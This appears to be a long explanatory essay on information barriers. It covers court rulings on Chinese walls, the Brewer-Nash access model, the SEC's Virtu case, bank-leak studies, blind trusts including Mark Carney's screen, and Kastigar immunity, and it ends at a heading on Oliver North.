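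KPMG's wall was better at protecting documents than at keeping people apart. It separated two teams within a single department of more than 100 staff, and members of both teams rotated to and from other projects. Lord Millett thought this made unwitting disclosure very difficult to prevent. He also said that an effective wall should be an established part of the firm's structure, whereas KPMG had set this one up for the occasion and relied on sworn statements from its staff. Those statements might establish what staff believed they knew in the summer of 1998, but they could not rule out a careless conversation that autumn. By contrast, CMS Law-Now's *House of Lords rule on the inadequacy of Chinese Walls* (1999) reports that he described good practice in financial services as having permanent arrangements between separate departments.

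The ruling alarmed the large accountancy firms. According to Accountancy Age's *Big Five* (1999), it called for physical separation even in dining areas, which experts privately thought almost impossible within a forensic department.

The Robson Rhodes case came three months later and showed that a new barrier could still be enough. The firm had been helping 659 investors in the Lloyd's insurance market sue their auditors, Pannell Kerr Forster, when it announced a merger with those auditors. The investors asked the High Court to stop the merger. Mr Justice Laddie refused because he judged the barrier by whether it would work, however recently the firm had put it up. Only three people still at Robson Rhodes had done the main work, so isolating them was feasible. Until the lawsuits ended, they could not work in the same premises as anyone involved in the disputed audits or the lawsuits, or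 have professional contact with them.

The judge did not ban social contact, because he considered the risk of a leak at a Christmas party fanciful. That view is hard to reconcile with the seepage described in *David Lee*. One of the investors had warned that Pannell Kerr Forster might learn something even from a silence. The judge probably banned only professional contact because a wider ban would have excluded the three from the merged firm altogether. He was more cautious about mistakes at work, and did not require the investors to describe how a leak might happen, because nobody can predict how mistakes will be made.

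The strict test protects former clients, but not necessarily other people whose secrets a firm holds. Legal Futures' *Court of Appeal upholds law firm’s Chinese wall* reports a later case in which the complaint came from a former opponent of a small law firm's client. The Court of Appeal agreed that the KPMG principles did not apply, and the firm could keep working with its information barrier in place.

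The rules for American lawyers are stricter about who may use a wall and more specific about how to build one. Under Model Rule 1.10 of the American Bar Association, which states adopt with variations, one lawyer's conflict of interest normally disqualifies the whole firm. But when a lawyer brings the conflict from a previous firm, the new firm can still take the case if it screens him from it in good time and gives him no part of the fee. It must also promptly send the former client written notice describing the screen, and later certify that it has complied.

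This exception would not help a law firm in KPMG's position, because the firm itself had done the earlier work. It would need the former client's consent even if its wall was effective. English law lets such a firm try to prove that its wall is effective, but does not list steps that guarantee success. The American rule is easier to follow and to check, but a partner can still carelessly disclose confidential information after the firm has completed every step.

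### A wall that depends on what a person has read

The barriers described so far require someone to decide who belongs on which side. In 1989 the computer scientists David Brewer and Michael Nash proposed a model in which a person's access depends on what they have already read. The model groups competing companies into conflict classes. A person can start with any company's files, but after reading about one company in a class, they may not read about the others in that class.

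*The Chinese Wall Policy*, a university lecture by Young, gives the example of a lawyer who advises American Airlines on product liability. She could also advise McDonald's, but not United Airlines, which competes with American. The two airlines therefore belong to one conflict class and McDonald's to another. At first, the lawyer may open any of the three companies' files. Once she opens one of American's, the system permanently blocks her from United's but still lets her open McDonald's. A colleague who opens United's files first is blocked from American's instead.

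In symbols, let c(f) be the company that file f is about and k(f) that company's conflict class. A person who has already read the files in set R may open f only if, for every file g in R,

c(g) = c(f) or k(g) ≠ k(f).

The firm therefore needs at least as many people as there are companies in its largest conflict class. A firm with five airline clients needs at least five lawyers, however little work each airline brings in.

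Even if everyone follows the reading rule, information can travel through a third client's files. Suppose the first lawyer reads about American and McDonald's, and her colleague reads about United and McDonald's. If the first lawyer writes something about American's plans in a McDonald's file, her colleague can read it there. The model therefore also restricts writing, so that a person may add to one company's files only if she can read no confidential files about any other company. The lawyer who has read about both American and McDonald's can then write in neither company's files, which makes it hard for her to do her job.

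Kessler (1992), in *On the Chinese Wall Model*, considered this rule very restrictive and proposed letting the conflicts change as information moves. In the airline example, once information about American might have entered McDonald's files, the system would treat those files as conflicting with United's. This approach permits more writing but also creates more walls.

Applied to KPMG, the model would have excluded anyone who had opened the prince's files, regardless of what they remembered. That would have been simpler than interviewing staff and collecting sworn statements. But the model depends on someone putting the right companies and people in the same conflict class, and KPMG's partners had decided there was no conflict. It also covers only what people open on a computer, so it would not have stopped two colleagues from talking.

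### A wall that customers heard about

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sued the brokerage Virtu Americas and its parent company in 2023, alleging that Virtu had told customers about a barrier that did not work. According to the SEC's *Virtu Financial Inc. and Virtu Americas LLC* (2023), Virtu executed share orders for large institutions, traded for its own profit, and claimed to keep the two businesses apart. A database held details of the institutions' completed orders, including the customers' identities. The SEC alleged that from about January 2018 to April 2019, practically anyone at Virtu, including the traders who worked for its own profit, could open the database with either of two generic logins that staff widely shared.

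Data on completed orders could still be valuable. A large investor often spreads a purchase over several days to avoid pushing up the price. A trader who saw that an investor had been buying one company's shares all day could guess that it would buy more the next day, and buy before it did. Meanwhile, according to the SEC, Virtu told some customers that only employees who needed the data could see it. Some of those customers kept sending orders and paying commission.

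In August 2024 a judge refused to dismiss the case. The National Law Review reports that lawyers for both sides agreed at the hearing that there was no directly relevant precedent on section 15(g), so firms had little guidance from the courts on how good their procedures had to be. The parties settled before trial. The SEC's *Virtu Financial, Inc.; Virtu Americas LLC* (2025) records that on 2 December 2025 the court ordered Virtu Americas to pay a $2.5 million penalty and permanently barred it from violating section 15(g). Virtu Americas neither admitted nor denied the allegations. The SEC dropped its remaining claims, including those about misleading customers and all its claims against the parent company.

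The settlement did not establish whether any trader had exploited the data. According to Investment Executive's *Court settlement*, the SEC alleged that Virtu had not tracked who opened the data and so could not determine whether its traders had used it.

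## Testing whether a barrier leaks

Even complete access records might not have settled whether Virtu's traders used the exposed data. A log can show that a trader opened a file, but not that a loan officer gave information away by wincing when the trader mentioned a company. In *Financial Conglomerates and Chinese Walls*, the law professor Andrew Tuch points out that any witnesses probably took part in the wrongdoing.

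Investigators have to infer leaks from what people do. If a bank's traders do unusually well in the shares of companies whose secrets the bank holds, the secrets may have reached them, but the traders may also be skilled or lucky.

### Ruling out skill and luck

*Financial Conglomerates and Information Barriers* (Tuch, 2014) borrows a method from forensic finance, in which economists look for signs of wrongdoing in trading statistics, to separate these explanations. An investigator first calculates the return a firm earned on companies' shares while it held secrets about them, for example while advising on their mergers. She then compares that return with three others, after adjusting all of them for market-wide movements.

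Suppose a bank's traders beat the market by 3% in the shares of companies the bank was advising. If they also beat it by 3% in the rest of their portfolio, they may simply be skilful. If they only matched the market there, skill is a poor explanation.

The advised companies might have been easy to analyze, so that any competent trader would have done well. The investigator therefore looks at what comparable firms earned on the same shares. If they only matched the market, she can rule out that explanation too. The bank might still happen to advise companies its own traders understand unusually well, so she also looks at what it earned on the same shares when it held no secrets about those companies. If that return also matches the market, Tuch thinks the only plausible explanation left is that the barrier failed.

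He wanted regulators to make financial firms publish these figures and to fine any firm that could not rebut the inference. Publishing the figures would not be enough on its own, because much of the harm falls on other investors, and a bank's clients have no reason to punish the bank for that.

Tuch acknowledges several limits. The method works only where outsiders know when a firm held secrets. It needs many transactions, so it cannot show that the barrier failed in any particular one. Experts may dispute the statistics, and firms may try to manipulate them. The method would also miss a leak that made traders worse off, such as a half-heard remark that led them to buy the wrong company's shares.

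### What German banks bought before the news

Economists have looked for leaks in trading results, with conflicting findings. Massa and Rehman reported in 2008 that mutual funds traded profitably in companies that borrowed from a bank in the fund's own group. Chen and Martin's study, which Martin summarizes in *Does Information Flow Over the Walls within Large Banking Conglomerates*, found that banks' own share analysts benefited from the banks' lending relationships. But Griffin, Shu and Topaloglu found little sign in 2012 that investment banks' clients or market-makers traded on what the banks knew as advisers. They used data on individual trades, and doubted earlier results that typically relied on quarterly holdings data.

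The most detailed evidence of leaks comes from *Know Your Customer*, a working paper by Haselmann, Leuz and Schreiber (2023, revised July 2026). Germany let banks trade shares for their own profit while lending to the same companies, provided that ethical walls kept the lenders' information from the traders. Haselmann and colleagues matched the trades that 47 banks reported to BaFin, the financial supervisor, with the central bank's register of loans. They analysed about 168 million trades around 39,994 corporate events at 618 listed companies between 2012 and 2017. They counted a bank as a company's main lender if it was the company's largest lender or provided at least a quarter of its loans.

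Their most useful events were unscheduled announcements, such as profit warnings and special dividends. A skilful analyst may predict results that come out on a known date, but should find it harder to foresee an announcement that nobody is expecting. They concentrated on announcements that moved the share price by more than 2% relative to the market, since these had evidently surprised other investors.

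One measure was how often a bank made a well-timed round trip, which meant buying before good news and selling afterwards, or selling before bad news and buying afterwards. A bank that decided each trade by tossing a coin would manage this 25% of the time. Across all the banks and all types of event, the figure was 25.7%, barely better than chance. Before the large unscheduled announcements, being the company's main lender raised the figure by 6.2 percentage points, to about 32%.

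A barrier could produce that result even if it held most of the time. If traders who heard the news always timed their trades perfectly, and otherwise did no better than anyone else, they would need to hear about only one event in twelve, because 25.7% + 74.3% ÷ 12 is about 31.9%. If they sometimes misjudged or ignored what they heard, the leaks would have to be more frequent.

A main lender earned roughly €400,000 more per quarter from trading a borrower's shares than from trading another company's shares. The banks made no profit on average from trading shares of companies with which they had no lending relationship.

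Haselmann and colleagues tested several ways expertise might explain this. A bank traded successfully around a company's surprises only while it was the company's main lender. If its traders had come to understand the company by studying it, their advantage should have begun before the loan and lasted after it. The effect was also about three times as large in the quarter after a new loan, when the bank probably had fresh information about the borrower.

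A further test used events that involved two companies. Suppose a bank lends to Company A, which is about to take over Company B, but not to Company B. A's main lender was about 20 percentage points more likely to make a well-timed round trip in B's shares around joint announcements like this, but had no advantage around B's other news. If the bank's traders were simply experts on Company B, they should have done well on both occasions.

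The design includes versions of all three of Tuch's comparisons: with the same bank's trades in other companies, with other banks' trades around the same news, and with the same bank's trades in the same company at other times. The researchers still could not observe anyone passing on information. But expertise is an unlikely explanation for a trading advantage that appears with a loan, disappears when the loan ends, and extends to another company only when the borrower is involved.

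They also looked for signs that banks were hiding their trading. Main lenders built up their well-timed positions through more trades than other banks did, and the same bank changed how it traded a company's shares when it became that company's main lender. This is not conclusive, because splitting an order can also get a better price. The main lenders' advantage disappeared for news that moved a share by more than 10%. Nearly all the insider-trading prosecutions in BaFin's annual reports for those years involved moves of that size. The banks may have been avoiding attention, but large moves are rarer, which makes an effect harder to detect.

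Other traders seem to have been suspicious of main lenders. When banks trade directly with each other instead of on an exchange, each knows who the other is. In those deals, main lenders got worse prices for their borrowers' shares, by a little over a fifth of the usual gap between buying and selling prices. A bank with a sound barrier might also have got worse prices if it could not convince the other side that its traders had no inside information.

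### The risk managers above the wall

Some information may have reached the traders without anyone tipping them off. A bank's risk managers work above the wall because banking rules require them to oversee loans and trading positions together. They also set limits on how much the traders can hold.

Suppose the trading desk has taken a short position in a company, which is a bet that its shares will fall. The company then tells its loan officer at the bank that it is about to receive a takeover bid. The risk manager can see that the bank will lose money when the bid becomes public. If she does nothing, she allows a loss she is there to prevent. If she cuts the trader's limit, he has to buy the shares back, and he may guess why. Even if he guesses nothing, the information has influenced his trade, so the bank could lose its defence under the EU rules.

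Haselmann and colleagues worked out what each bank held 15 days before an event. Main lenders with short positions bought heavily before good news, which reduced or closed those positions. Before bad news, main lenders that owned the shares sold them, while those that owned none did not start to short them. One would expect this pattern if somebody was trying to reduce the bank's risk.

The researchers had no data on the limits, and they acknowledge that a direct tip to the trader could have produced the same trades. Risk management also cannot explain why some main lenders that already owned a borrower's shares bought more before good news, since a manager who only restricts positions would have no reason to cause those purchases.

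A bank could avoid sending signals through its limits by capping its position in every borrower's shares in advance and not changing the cap when news arrives. Like the fixed bill in Lampson's proposal, the cap would reveal nothing. But the bank would have to accept some losses that its risk managers could foresee.

### Currency dealers and the funds in their group

*China Walls* (Lee, Nathan and Wang, 2024) reached almost the opposite conclusion about a different barrier. It examined about 20 million currency trades involving the Israeli shekel between January 2019 and March 2024. Large banking groups contain dealers, which trade currencies with customers, and funds, which invest money for clients. Ethical walls separate a group's dealers from its funds, but not the funds from each other.

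Lee and colleagues identified days when a dealer made a trade in the top 0.1% of its own trades by size, which they took as a sign that it had valuable information. They checked whether funds in the same group traded more than usual. Public news might make every fund trade more, so they compared these funds with unrelated ones that never dealt with the dealer. They measured each fund's activity in standard deviations, a unit based on how much its own daily trading normally varied.

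The researchers detected no rise in activity among the walled-off funds on the day of the large trade, and could rule out a rise above 0.53 standard deviations with 95% confidence. But activity rose by 0.76 standard deviations among outside funds that were regular customers of the dealer, even though they excluded any fund that traded with the dealer on that day or the next five. Dealers apparently shared information with their customers, and the method could detect it.

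The absence of sharing would be weak evidence that the walls work if companies in the same group had no wish to share. So Lee and colleagues repeated the test on pairs of funds in the same group that had no wall between them and used different dealers. When one fund made an exceptionally large trade, activity in the other rose by 1.80 standard deviations. They conclude that the dealers and funds would share information intensely without the walls.

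The comparison probably exaggerates what the walls prevent. If one manager runs several funds, he may place the same trade for all of them on the same day. Activity would then rise in every fund without any information passing between people who make separate decisions.

The finding of no sharing is also imprecise. The test could not have excluded a rise of 0.5 among the walled-off funds, which would be about two thirds as large as the rise among regular customers. When Lee and colleagues average over the event day and the days after it, they estimate a rise of 0.02 for the walled-off funds and 0.15 for the customers. But the first estimate has a standard error of 0.20, so the true rise among the walled-off funds could easily have been as large as the customers'.

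The evidence is firmer in the other direction. When a fund made the large trade, the researchers could rule out an increase in activity of more than 0.082 among dealers in its own group, while activity among its regular dealers rose by about 0.18.

An awkward result in the December 2024 version is that activity rose clearly on both sides of the wall among dealers and funds that both did an above-average share of their business in swaps (agreements to exchange currencies and later reverse the exchange). Some false positives are likely when researchers divide their data in many ways, but finding one in each direction for the same group is harder to attribute to chance. A later version omits the result, so it may have been an error.

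### Why one barrier seemed to leak and the other did not

Lee and colleagues suggest that timing may partly explain the difference. The German data stop in 2017, while American reforms passed after the 2008 financial crisis were still taking effect, and the shekel data begin in 2019. Most of the studies that found leaks used even older data. If walls have improved since then, the German results may be weak evidence about banks today, even though the paper was last revised in 2026.

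The regulators differed too. Israel does not enforce these walls itself, so the pressure on the groups in the shekel study came from abroad, particularly from the SEC, which can punish a firm for a weak wall without proving misuse. Stricter law does not always help. A German reform that banks had to comply with by July 2016 forced the largest trading operations into separate subsidiaries but left risk management centralized. Haselmann and colleagues found similar signs of informed trading before and after the reform.

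Secrets about a company may also be more tempting to use than secrets about a currency. The large unscheduled announcements in the German study moved share prices by 6.5% on average. A dealer's knowledge of shekel orders is unlikely to be worth as much, and it loses its value within days. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because the funds without walls responded strongly.

The most important difference is probably which parts of the business the walls separated. The German lenders and traders worked for the same bank, and risk managers had to consider both groups' positions together. The dealers and funds in the shekel study had little to do with each other, and traded directly only four times in five years, for a total of $5.51. Lee and colleagues describe a common rule that an executive above the wall who receives inside information must stay out of any business related to it.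 Someone who oversees a dealer and a fund can often follow that rule, but a bank's risk manager can't, because her job is to manage the related business.

The studies also differ on when a leak is most likely. Lee and colleagues reason that a firm that does not share its most valuable information is unlikely to share anything less valuable. But the German banks had an advantage before more modest surprises and not before the biggest news. If the banks were avoiding attention, a test limited to the most extreme events could miss much of the leakage. Because the shekel test measures extra trading, it would also miss a fund that used a tip to cancel its orders.

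The two results are therefore compatible. A wall between businesses that rarely need to coordinate can probably hold, at least when a regulator is looking for weaknesses. The German evidence is more worrying for a bank whose lenders and traders share risk managers, even if its staff never gossip.

### How many events it takes to find a leak

Both studies pooled data from many firms. A bank testing only its own barrier has a much harder problem, because a well-timed trade is weak evidence of a leak. Suppose the chance of a well-timed round trip at each event is 25.7% if the barrier is sound and 31.9% if it leaks. An investigator who initially thinks the two possibilities are equally likely should raise her estimate that the barrier leaks from 50% to only about 55% after seeing one such trade.

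She can do better by counting over many events. Let p₀ be the rate for a sound barrier and p₁ the rate for a leaky one. A test at the usual 5% significance level will wrongly flag a sound barrier 5% of the time. To give it 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the leaky barrier, she needs approximately

n = [1.96 √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₁ − p₀)²

events. With p₀ = 0.257 and p₁ = 0.319, that comes to about 400. This assumes that she already knows the rate for a sound barrier and that the events are independent. If she has to estimate the sound rate from the bank's trades in other companies, she needs about 840 events of each kind. A leak that raised the rate by only half as much would be about four times as hard to find, requiring around 1,600 events even if she knew the sound rate.

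The companies in Haselmann and colleagues' data averaged 6.42 unscheduled earnings or dividend events over six years, or about 1.07 a year. The main lenders had 11 such borrowers on average, so they averaged fewer than 12 events a year. At that rate, a bank that traded before and after every event would need about 34 years to reach 400. A bank with 50 borrowers would need seven and a half years, and by then many of the staff would have changed jobs. It would take longer in practice, because some of these events hardly move the share price and banks often do not trade around them. A bank sees each event only once, whereas an AI developer could rerun the same case thousands of times with only the secret changed.

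A regulator can pool events from many banks. Twenty-eight banks, the number of main lenders in the German study, could supply 400 events in about fifteen months if each had 11 borrowers. Pooling would show whether barriers leak on average, but not which bank's barrier leaks. BaFin had the trading records and the central bank had the loan register, but nobody had linked the two for supervision before the German study.

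## Setting up a blind trust

A minister has to know about the matters she decides, so a government can't keep information about them from her as a bank can keep news of a merger from its traders. With a blind trust, she keeps her public powers but gives up knowledge and control of her own investments. If she doesn't know whether she owns shares in Company A, she has no financial reason to favour it.

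### The American rules, step by step

American federal officials can set up a "qualified" blind trust under the Ethics in Government Act of 1978. Executive branch officials need approval from the Office of Government Ethics before they sign anything. The office's *Model Qualified Blind Trust Provisions* (2025) provides the wording and states that federal law does not recognize a trust signed before the office has certified it. Members of Congress apply to their own chamber's ethics committee.

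The official then needs a trustee who has no ties to her. The Code of Federal Regulations (2003) required the trustee to be independent "in fact and in appearance" and allowed only certain financial institutions to serve, so a family lawyer or a brother-in-law could not.

Next she transfers her assets, which must normally be free of any restriction on their sale. Within 30 days of approval, she files the trust document and a list of the transferred assets, and the public can read the list. From then on, the trustee alone decides what to buy and sell.

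The official may ask the trustee for cash. Any other message about the trust must be in writing, and in the executive branch the ethics office must approve it first. She may describe her general needs, such as a higher income. She may also order the sale of an original asset if new duties have made it a conflict of interest. She may not suggest a purchase or try to find out what the trust holds.

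The trustee can still tell her the trust's total value each quarter and its net income or loss. She also receives a tax summary that groups the income into broad categories without naming the companies that paid it. Under the statute, as PolicyRisk's *Title 5, §13104* summarizes it, disclosing forbidden information can bring a civil penalty of up to $10,000 for a wilful breach or $5,000 for a negligent one.

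The trustee must also tell her when the trust has disposed of an original asset or its holding of that asset has fallen below $1,000 in value. Until she receives that notice, the asset counts as hers under the conflict-of-interest laws. An executive-branch official can commit a crime by knowingly taking part in a matter that affects it. Assets that the trustee buys later do not count as hers, because she doesn't know about them.

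A qualified diversified trust avoids the wait because its assets do not count as the official's even at the start. It is open only to an official whose portfolio is already widely spread, easy to sell, and free of companies with substantial activities in her area of responsibility. She may remember all the assets, but no single one matters much to her.

### The owner remembers what went in

An official who sets up an ordinary blind trust knows everything in it on the first day. The Congressional Research Service explains in *The Use of Blind Trusts By Federal Officials* that the trust becomes blind "eventually", as the trustee sells the original assets and buys others.

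How long this takes depends on the trustee. Suppose an official puts equal amounts into 25 companies, and each year the trustee replaces 40% of the original holdings that are left. After one year, 15 of the original companies remain. After two years, nine remain, or 36%. In general, if the trustee replaces a share r each year, the share still known after t years is

(1 − r)ᵗ.

If the trustee sells 40% of the remaining original holdings each year, about 13% of the original holdings are left at the end of a four-year term. At 10% a year, about 66% are left, so the official knows most of what she owns throughout her term.

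Canada's rules differ from the American ones. According to the House of Commons ethics committee's *Review of the Conflict of Interest Act* (2026), a Canadian trustee may not tell the owner anything about the trust's composition. Without notices of sales, an official can still have a financial reason to favor companies whose shares the trustee has already sold. Suppose each of the 25 companies could gain from a government decision that would be worth $10,000 to the official if she still owned its shares. With American notices, she knows after two years that nine of the decisions would each be worth $10,000 to her and the other sixteen nothing. Without notices, but knowing how fast the trustee sells, she sees a 36% chance that she still owns shares in each company, so every decision is worth $3,600 to her on average.

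The total temptation is $90,000 in both cases, but with notices she can remove all of it by staying out of nine decisions instead of all 25. An official who wrongly believes she still owns Company A may favour it as readily as one who does.

Even if the trustee tells her nothing about the holdings, she may still be able to infer them, because the Canadian rules allow periodic reports of the trust's overall value. If half of her money was in Company A, and the trust loses a fifth of its value when Company A's shares fall by 40% in an otherwise quiet market, she can guess that the trustee hasn't sold them.

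### Assets the trustee cannot replace

With a family company, the replacement rate may be close to zero. Buyers are scarce, and she would probably hear about a sale from her relatives or the newspapers. A trust can stop her from running the company, but she will still know that her family's wealth depends on it. Duff Conacher, who campaigns for stricter ethics rules in Canada and wants officials to sell their investments, told the committee that he would make an exception for family businesses if the official stayed out of every decision affecting the business, even a general one.

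Deferred pay is similar. A former employer may owe an official share options, or a bonus that depends on how a fund performs over the next decade. She often can't sell these rights. She also knows who will pay her and roughly what would increase the payment, so putting the contract in a trust hides nothing important from her.

### Mark Carney's trust and screen

Mark Carney faced both difficulties when he became prime minister of Canada in March 2025. He remembered his investments, and some of his pay was still to come. He had chaired Brookfield Asset Management, a large investment company. Western Standard, in *Ethics committee urges Carney to sell stocks*, reports that he had holdings in more than 600 companies and the equivalent of $9.8 million in stock options. Canadian law required him to sell assets such as shares or put them in a blind trust, and he chose the trust.

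The trust keeps Carney from learning about his holdings. Konrad von Finckenstein, the Conflict of Interest and Ethics Commissioner, told the committee that Carney has no contact with the trustee but knows what he handed over. Decisions about those companies could still make him money, so in July 2025 the two men agreed on a second barrier, a conflict-of-interest screen that keeps him from learning about certain government business.

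The screen covers Brookfield Asset Management, Brookfield Corporation, the payments company Stripe, and the companies they own or control that Carney knew of when he set up the trust. The published list has 103 names. The screen applies whether or not the trustee has since sold Carney's shares, so nobody has to reveal what the trust now holds.

Michael Sabia, Clerk of the Privy Council and Canada's most senior civil servant, and Marc-André Blanchard, Carney's chief of staff, run the screen from above the wall. The Government of Canada's *Review of the Conflict of Interest Act* (2025) sets out their procedure. A department that spots a possible conflict applies the screen at once as a precaution. Officials then assess the case, Sabia decides whether the screen applies, and Blanchard has to agree. If it applies, staff mark the papers as not to be shown to the prime minister, and another minister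 makes any decision needed.

Direct dealings between the government and a listed company, such as a contract, a grant or a meeting, trigger the screen automatically. But Carney may take part in a matter of general application, or in one that affects a listed company as part of a broad class, unless the company's interest is out of proportion to that of the others. This exception doesn't cover mortgage insurance, because Canada has only two main insurers and one of them, Sagen, is on the list.

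By November 2025 the administrators had decided 13 cases, consulting the Commissioner on each, and had applied the screen in six. Four of those six were still secret because publishing them would have told Carney about them. The declaration quoted in *Mark Carney's ethics screen has a huge hole* (Taylor, 2026) requires him to leave the room and inform the Commissioner if a screened matter reaches him anyway.

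Critics object most to the exception for general policies. Conacher claims that it covers 99% of decisions, though according to the government's briefing he gave no evidence for the figure. The exception is wider than it first appears because officials end their assessment once they classify a matter as general, before asking whether a listed company would gain disproportionately. The committee's Liberal members defended the exception, arguing that a prime minister couldn't govern if he had to avoid every policy that might affect his investments.

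Critics also object to the screen's administrators, because Carney can dismiss both of them. Von Finckenstein replied that they control which papers reach Carney. That is a good reason to involve them, but it doesn't make them independent. The minister who decides in Carney's place also owes him his job and can read the list of 103 companies, so he could favour one of them without Carney knowing.

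The Bureau reports in *Parliament's Ethics Committee Calls on Carney to Sell Brookfield Stakes* that neither administrator knows which assets are in a Brookfield fund whose performance will determine a future bonus for Carney. The Bureau is not neutral, because its own reporter testified to the committee in favour of compulsory sale.

In April 2026 the committee recommended that prime ministers sell all their controlled assets within 60 days of taking office. It also wanted non-partisan civil servants to run ministers' screens and keep a log that others could audit. The Liberal members dissented, calling compulsory sale a rule built around one individual.

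The screen was still operating, and still in dispute, in December 2026. *Carney's ethics screen "did not apply"*, a report by Rebel News, an outlet hostile to Carney, describes the government's written answers about an investment summit he hosted. The chief executives of both Brookfield companies attended. The government replied that Canada's public pension fund manager had chosen to invite them, that neither had a speaking role, and that Carney had not engaged with Brookfield's representatives. The Commissioner's office had helped determine that the screen did not apply.

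When conflict rules are combined with a blind trust, an official can respond to questions about a conflict by saying he does not know whether he has one. Western Standard's *Carney faces ethics probe over Vancouver condo bailout questions* reports that Carney gave this answer when asked about a plan to buy unsold flats, saying that his assets were in a blind trust and he did not know whether he had an actual conflict. His answer may be literally true, since the trustee could have sold everything, but he knows what he put in, and the Commissioner has acknowledged that the contents of such trusts do not change often.

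### When to sell, step aside or disclose instead

Selling the assets is better than a blind trust when they are easy to sell and the official can afford the tax. Selling immediately removes her financial motive, provided she puts the money into something her decisions can't noticeably affect, such as government bonds or a broad fund. If she wants a managed portfolio, she can sell everything first and put the cash in a blind trust, so that she never knows which assets the trustee buys with it.

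The usual objection to selling assets is that a large tax bill will keep able people out of office. Governments can reduce that bill. The United States, for example, lets executive-branch officials postpone capital gains tax if the ethics office certifies that they need to sell and they reinvest in approved assets. But selling doesn't solve the problem when the asset is a bonus that can't be sold to anyone else.

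Recusal, or stepping aside from a decision, is better than a blind trust when the conflict is narrow. A defence official who owns part of a dairy can keep it and leave any decisions about dairies to a colleague. This costs less than a trust and is easier for outsiders to check. It works badly for a prime minister with interests across the economy, because he would have to either step aside from much of his job or rely heavily on exceptions. Recusal also requires an official to know what she owns, so she can't use it for assets that a successful blind trust has hidden from her.

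Disclosure is better than a blind trust when the official can't step aside and will know what she owns either way. No statute requires American presidents or members of Congress to recuse themselves, and the Congressional Research Service (2003) describes public disclosure as the main safeguard for them. Disclosure leaves the official's financial motive in place, but voters and journalists can look for its effects. A blind trust makes that harder, because the official no longer has to publish what the trust holds. If the trustee sells little, the trust is worse than none, because the official has a good idea of what she owns while the public can't tell whether her earlier disclosure is still accurate.

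A blind trust is most useful for someone who has many marketable investments, a job too broad for recusal to be practical, and a trustee who replaces the original holdings quickly. If replacing them will take a year or two, the investor also needs to stay out of matters affecting the original companies in the meantime.

### Whether blind trusts change decisions

There is little evidence that blind trusts change what officials decide. The Canadian committee relied on testimony. Ontario's integrity commissioner, Cathryn Motherwell, said she had seen nothing to indicate that a trust does not work, and Quebec's ethics commissioner said much the same. Motherwell considers trusts effective enough that the eight Ontario ministers who have them do not have screens as well. But quiet favouritism is as hard to spot as most leaks, so the commissioners might not have noticed a failure.

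The American sale notices would allow a better test, like the one in the German bank study. Researchers could compare how an official treated Company A before and after she learned that the trustee had sold its shares. If she favoured the company only until the notice arrived, the trust had not protected her decisions while it held the shares. But few officials have such trusts, so there may not be enough cases.

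The evidence on public confidence is no better. Carney's trust and screen have not stopped the accusations against him. When he announced $2 billion in rebates for heat pumps, opponents pointed out that his 2025 filing had included shares in companies that make them. Juno News noted in *Conflict of interest?* that the filing did not establish whether he still held the shares. His opponents could read what had gone into the trust but had no way to check what was left. This is one bitter party dispute, so it can't show what voters in general think of blind trusts.

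## Keeping a prosecution free of evidence it may not use

Carney's critics could not make anyone prove that his blind trust worked. In US criminal cases, by contrast, the law bars prosecutors from using certain information that the government lawfully holds, and a judge can require them to show that they haven't used it.

The government usually gets such information in one of two ways. Congress or a grand jury (a panel of citizens that decides whether to bring charges) may force someone to answer questions about a crime he took part in by promising not to use his answers against him. Or agents with a search warrant may seize a computer that holds both the evidence they came for and a suspect's letters to her lawyer. The government could avoid learning this information by letting the witness stay silent or leaving the computer alone, but it would then lose the testimony or the evidence. Instead,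 it takes the information and tries to keep it from the prosecution.

### What Kastigar requires

Under the Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution, nobody has to be a witness against himself in a criminal case. From 1893, the federal government usually got an unwilling witness to testify by promising not to prosecute him for the crime he described. In 1970 Congress narrowed the promise. The government could still prosecute the witness, but not with his testimony or anything derived from it directly or indirectly.

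Some witnesses refused to testify to a grand jury in California on these terms, and a judge jailed them for contempt. In *Kastigar v. United States* (1972), five of the seven Supreme Court justices who took part upheld the new promise. Justice Powell wrote for the majority that the Constitution requires only that the witness end up in substantially the same position as if he had stayed silent. Keeping the transcript out of court would not be enough, because prosecutors could read it, learn where he hid the money, and produce the money instead. The ban therefore extends to derivative use, which means prosecutors may not follow a lead from the testimony or use evidence they found by focusing on someone because of it.

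The witnesses objected that nobody could enforce such a ban, because a prosecutor might pick up a name or a hunch from the testimony and cross-examination would not reveal it. Powell answered by putting the burden of proof on the government. Once a defendant shows that he testified under immunity about matters related to the prosecution, the government must prove that its evidence comes from "a legitimate source wholly independent of the compelled testimony". The defendant doesn't have to detect a leak or trust the prosecutors' good faith. KPMG bore a similar burden when it defended its wall.

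Under Kastigar, a court must decide whether the prosecution would have had the same evidence if the witness had said nothing. This resembles Goguen and Meseguer's test for a computer system, with compelled testimony taking the place of the deleted commands. An engineer can rerun the system without those commands, but a court sees only one investigation and has to rely on records of it.

### Recording the evidence before the witness speaks

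The U.S. Department of Justice's *Steps to Avoid Taint*, an archived page from its manual, lists three precautions for prosecutors who might later want to charge a witness. Before he testifies, they write a signed and dated memorandum summarizing the evidence they already have against him, with its dates and sources. They have his testimony recorded word for word and keep the record in a secure place, with a log of who has access. After he testifies, they note the date and source of any new evidence about him.

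Suppose a customs official has to testify on 1 May about a bribery ring. The prosecutors' memorandum, signed on 30 April, lists a shipping company's ledger and an interview with a driver. In his testimony, the official mentions the ledger, the driver and some cash in his cousin's garage. The prosecutors can still use the ledger and the driver's account, but they can't use his testimony as a reason to search the garage. If the cousin brings them the cash in June, their later notes will show where it came from, but they will still have to prove that the official's testimony didn't prompt her to come forward.

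The memorandum is strong evidence because it is dated. If the prosecutors had the ledger on 30 April, they did not get it from something the official said on 1 May. Proving that they made no use of his testimony is much harder, because that claim covers everything they did and thought afterwards.

The D.C. Circuit's *United States of America v. Oliver L. North* (1990) describes McDaniel, a case in which a federal prosecutor read three volumes of a man's testimony to a state grand jury without knowing that the man had immunity. The prosecutor therefore had no reason to keep the testimony apart from his other sources. The appeals court in that case concluded that he could not have wiped the testimony from his mind while he prepared and tried the case.

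Even when every piece of evidence has an independent source, compelled testimony can help a prosecutor decide whom to charge, whether to offer a plea bargain, and how to plan a cross-examination. Lawyers call this nonevidentiary use, and courts disagree about whether Kastigar forbids it. The McDaniel court thought it did. Another appeals court objected that this rule would in effect give a defendant complete immunity once a prosecutor or investigator on his case had seen his testimony.

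### Oliver North's televised testimony

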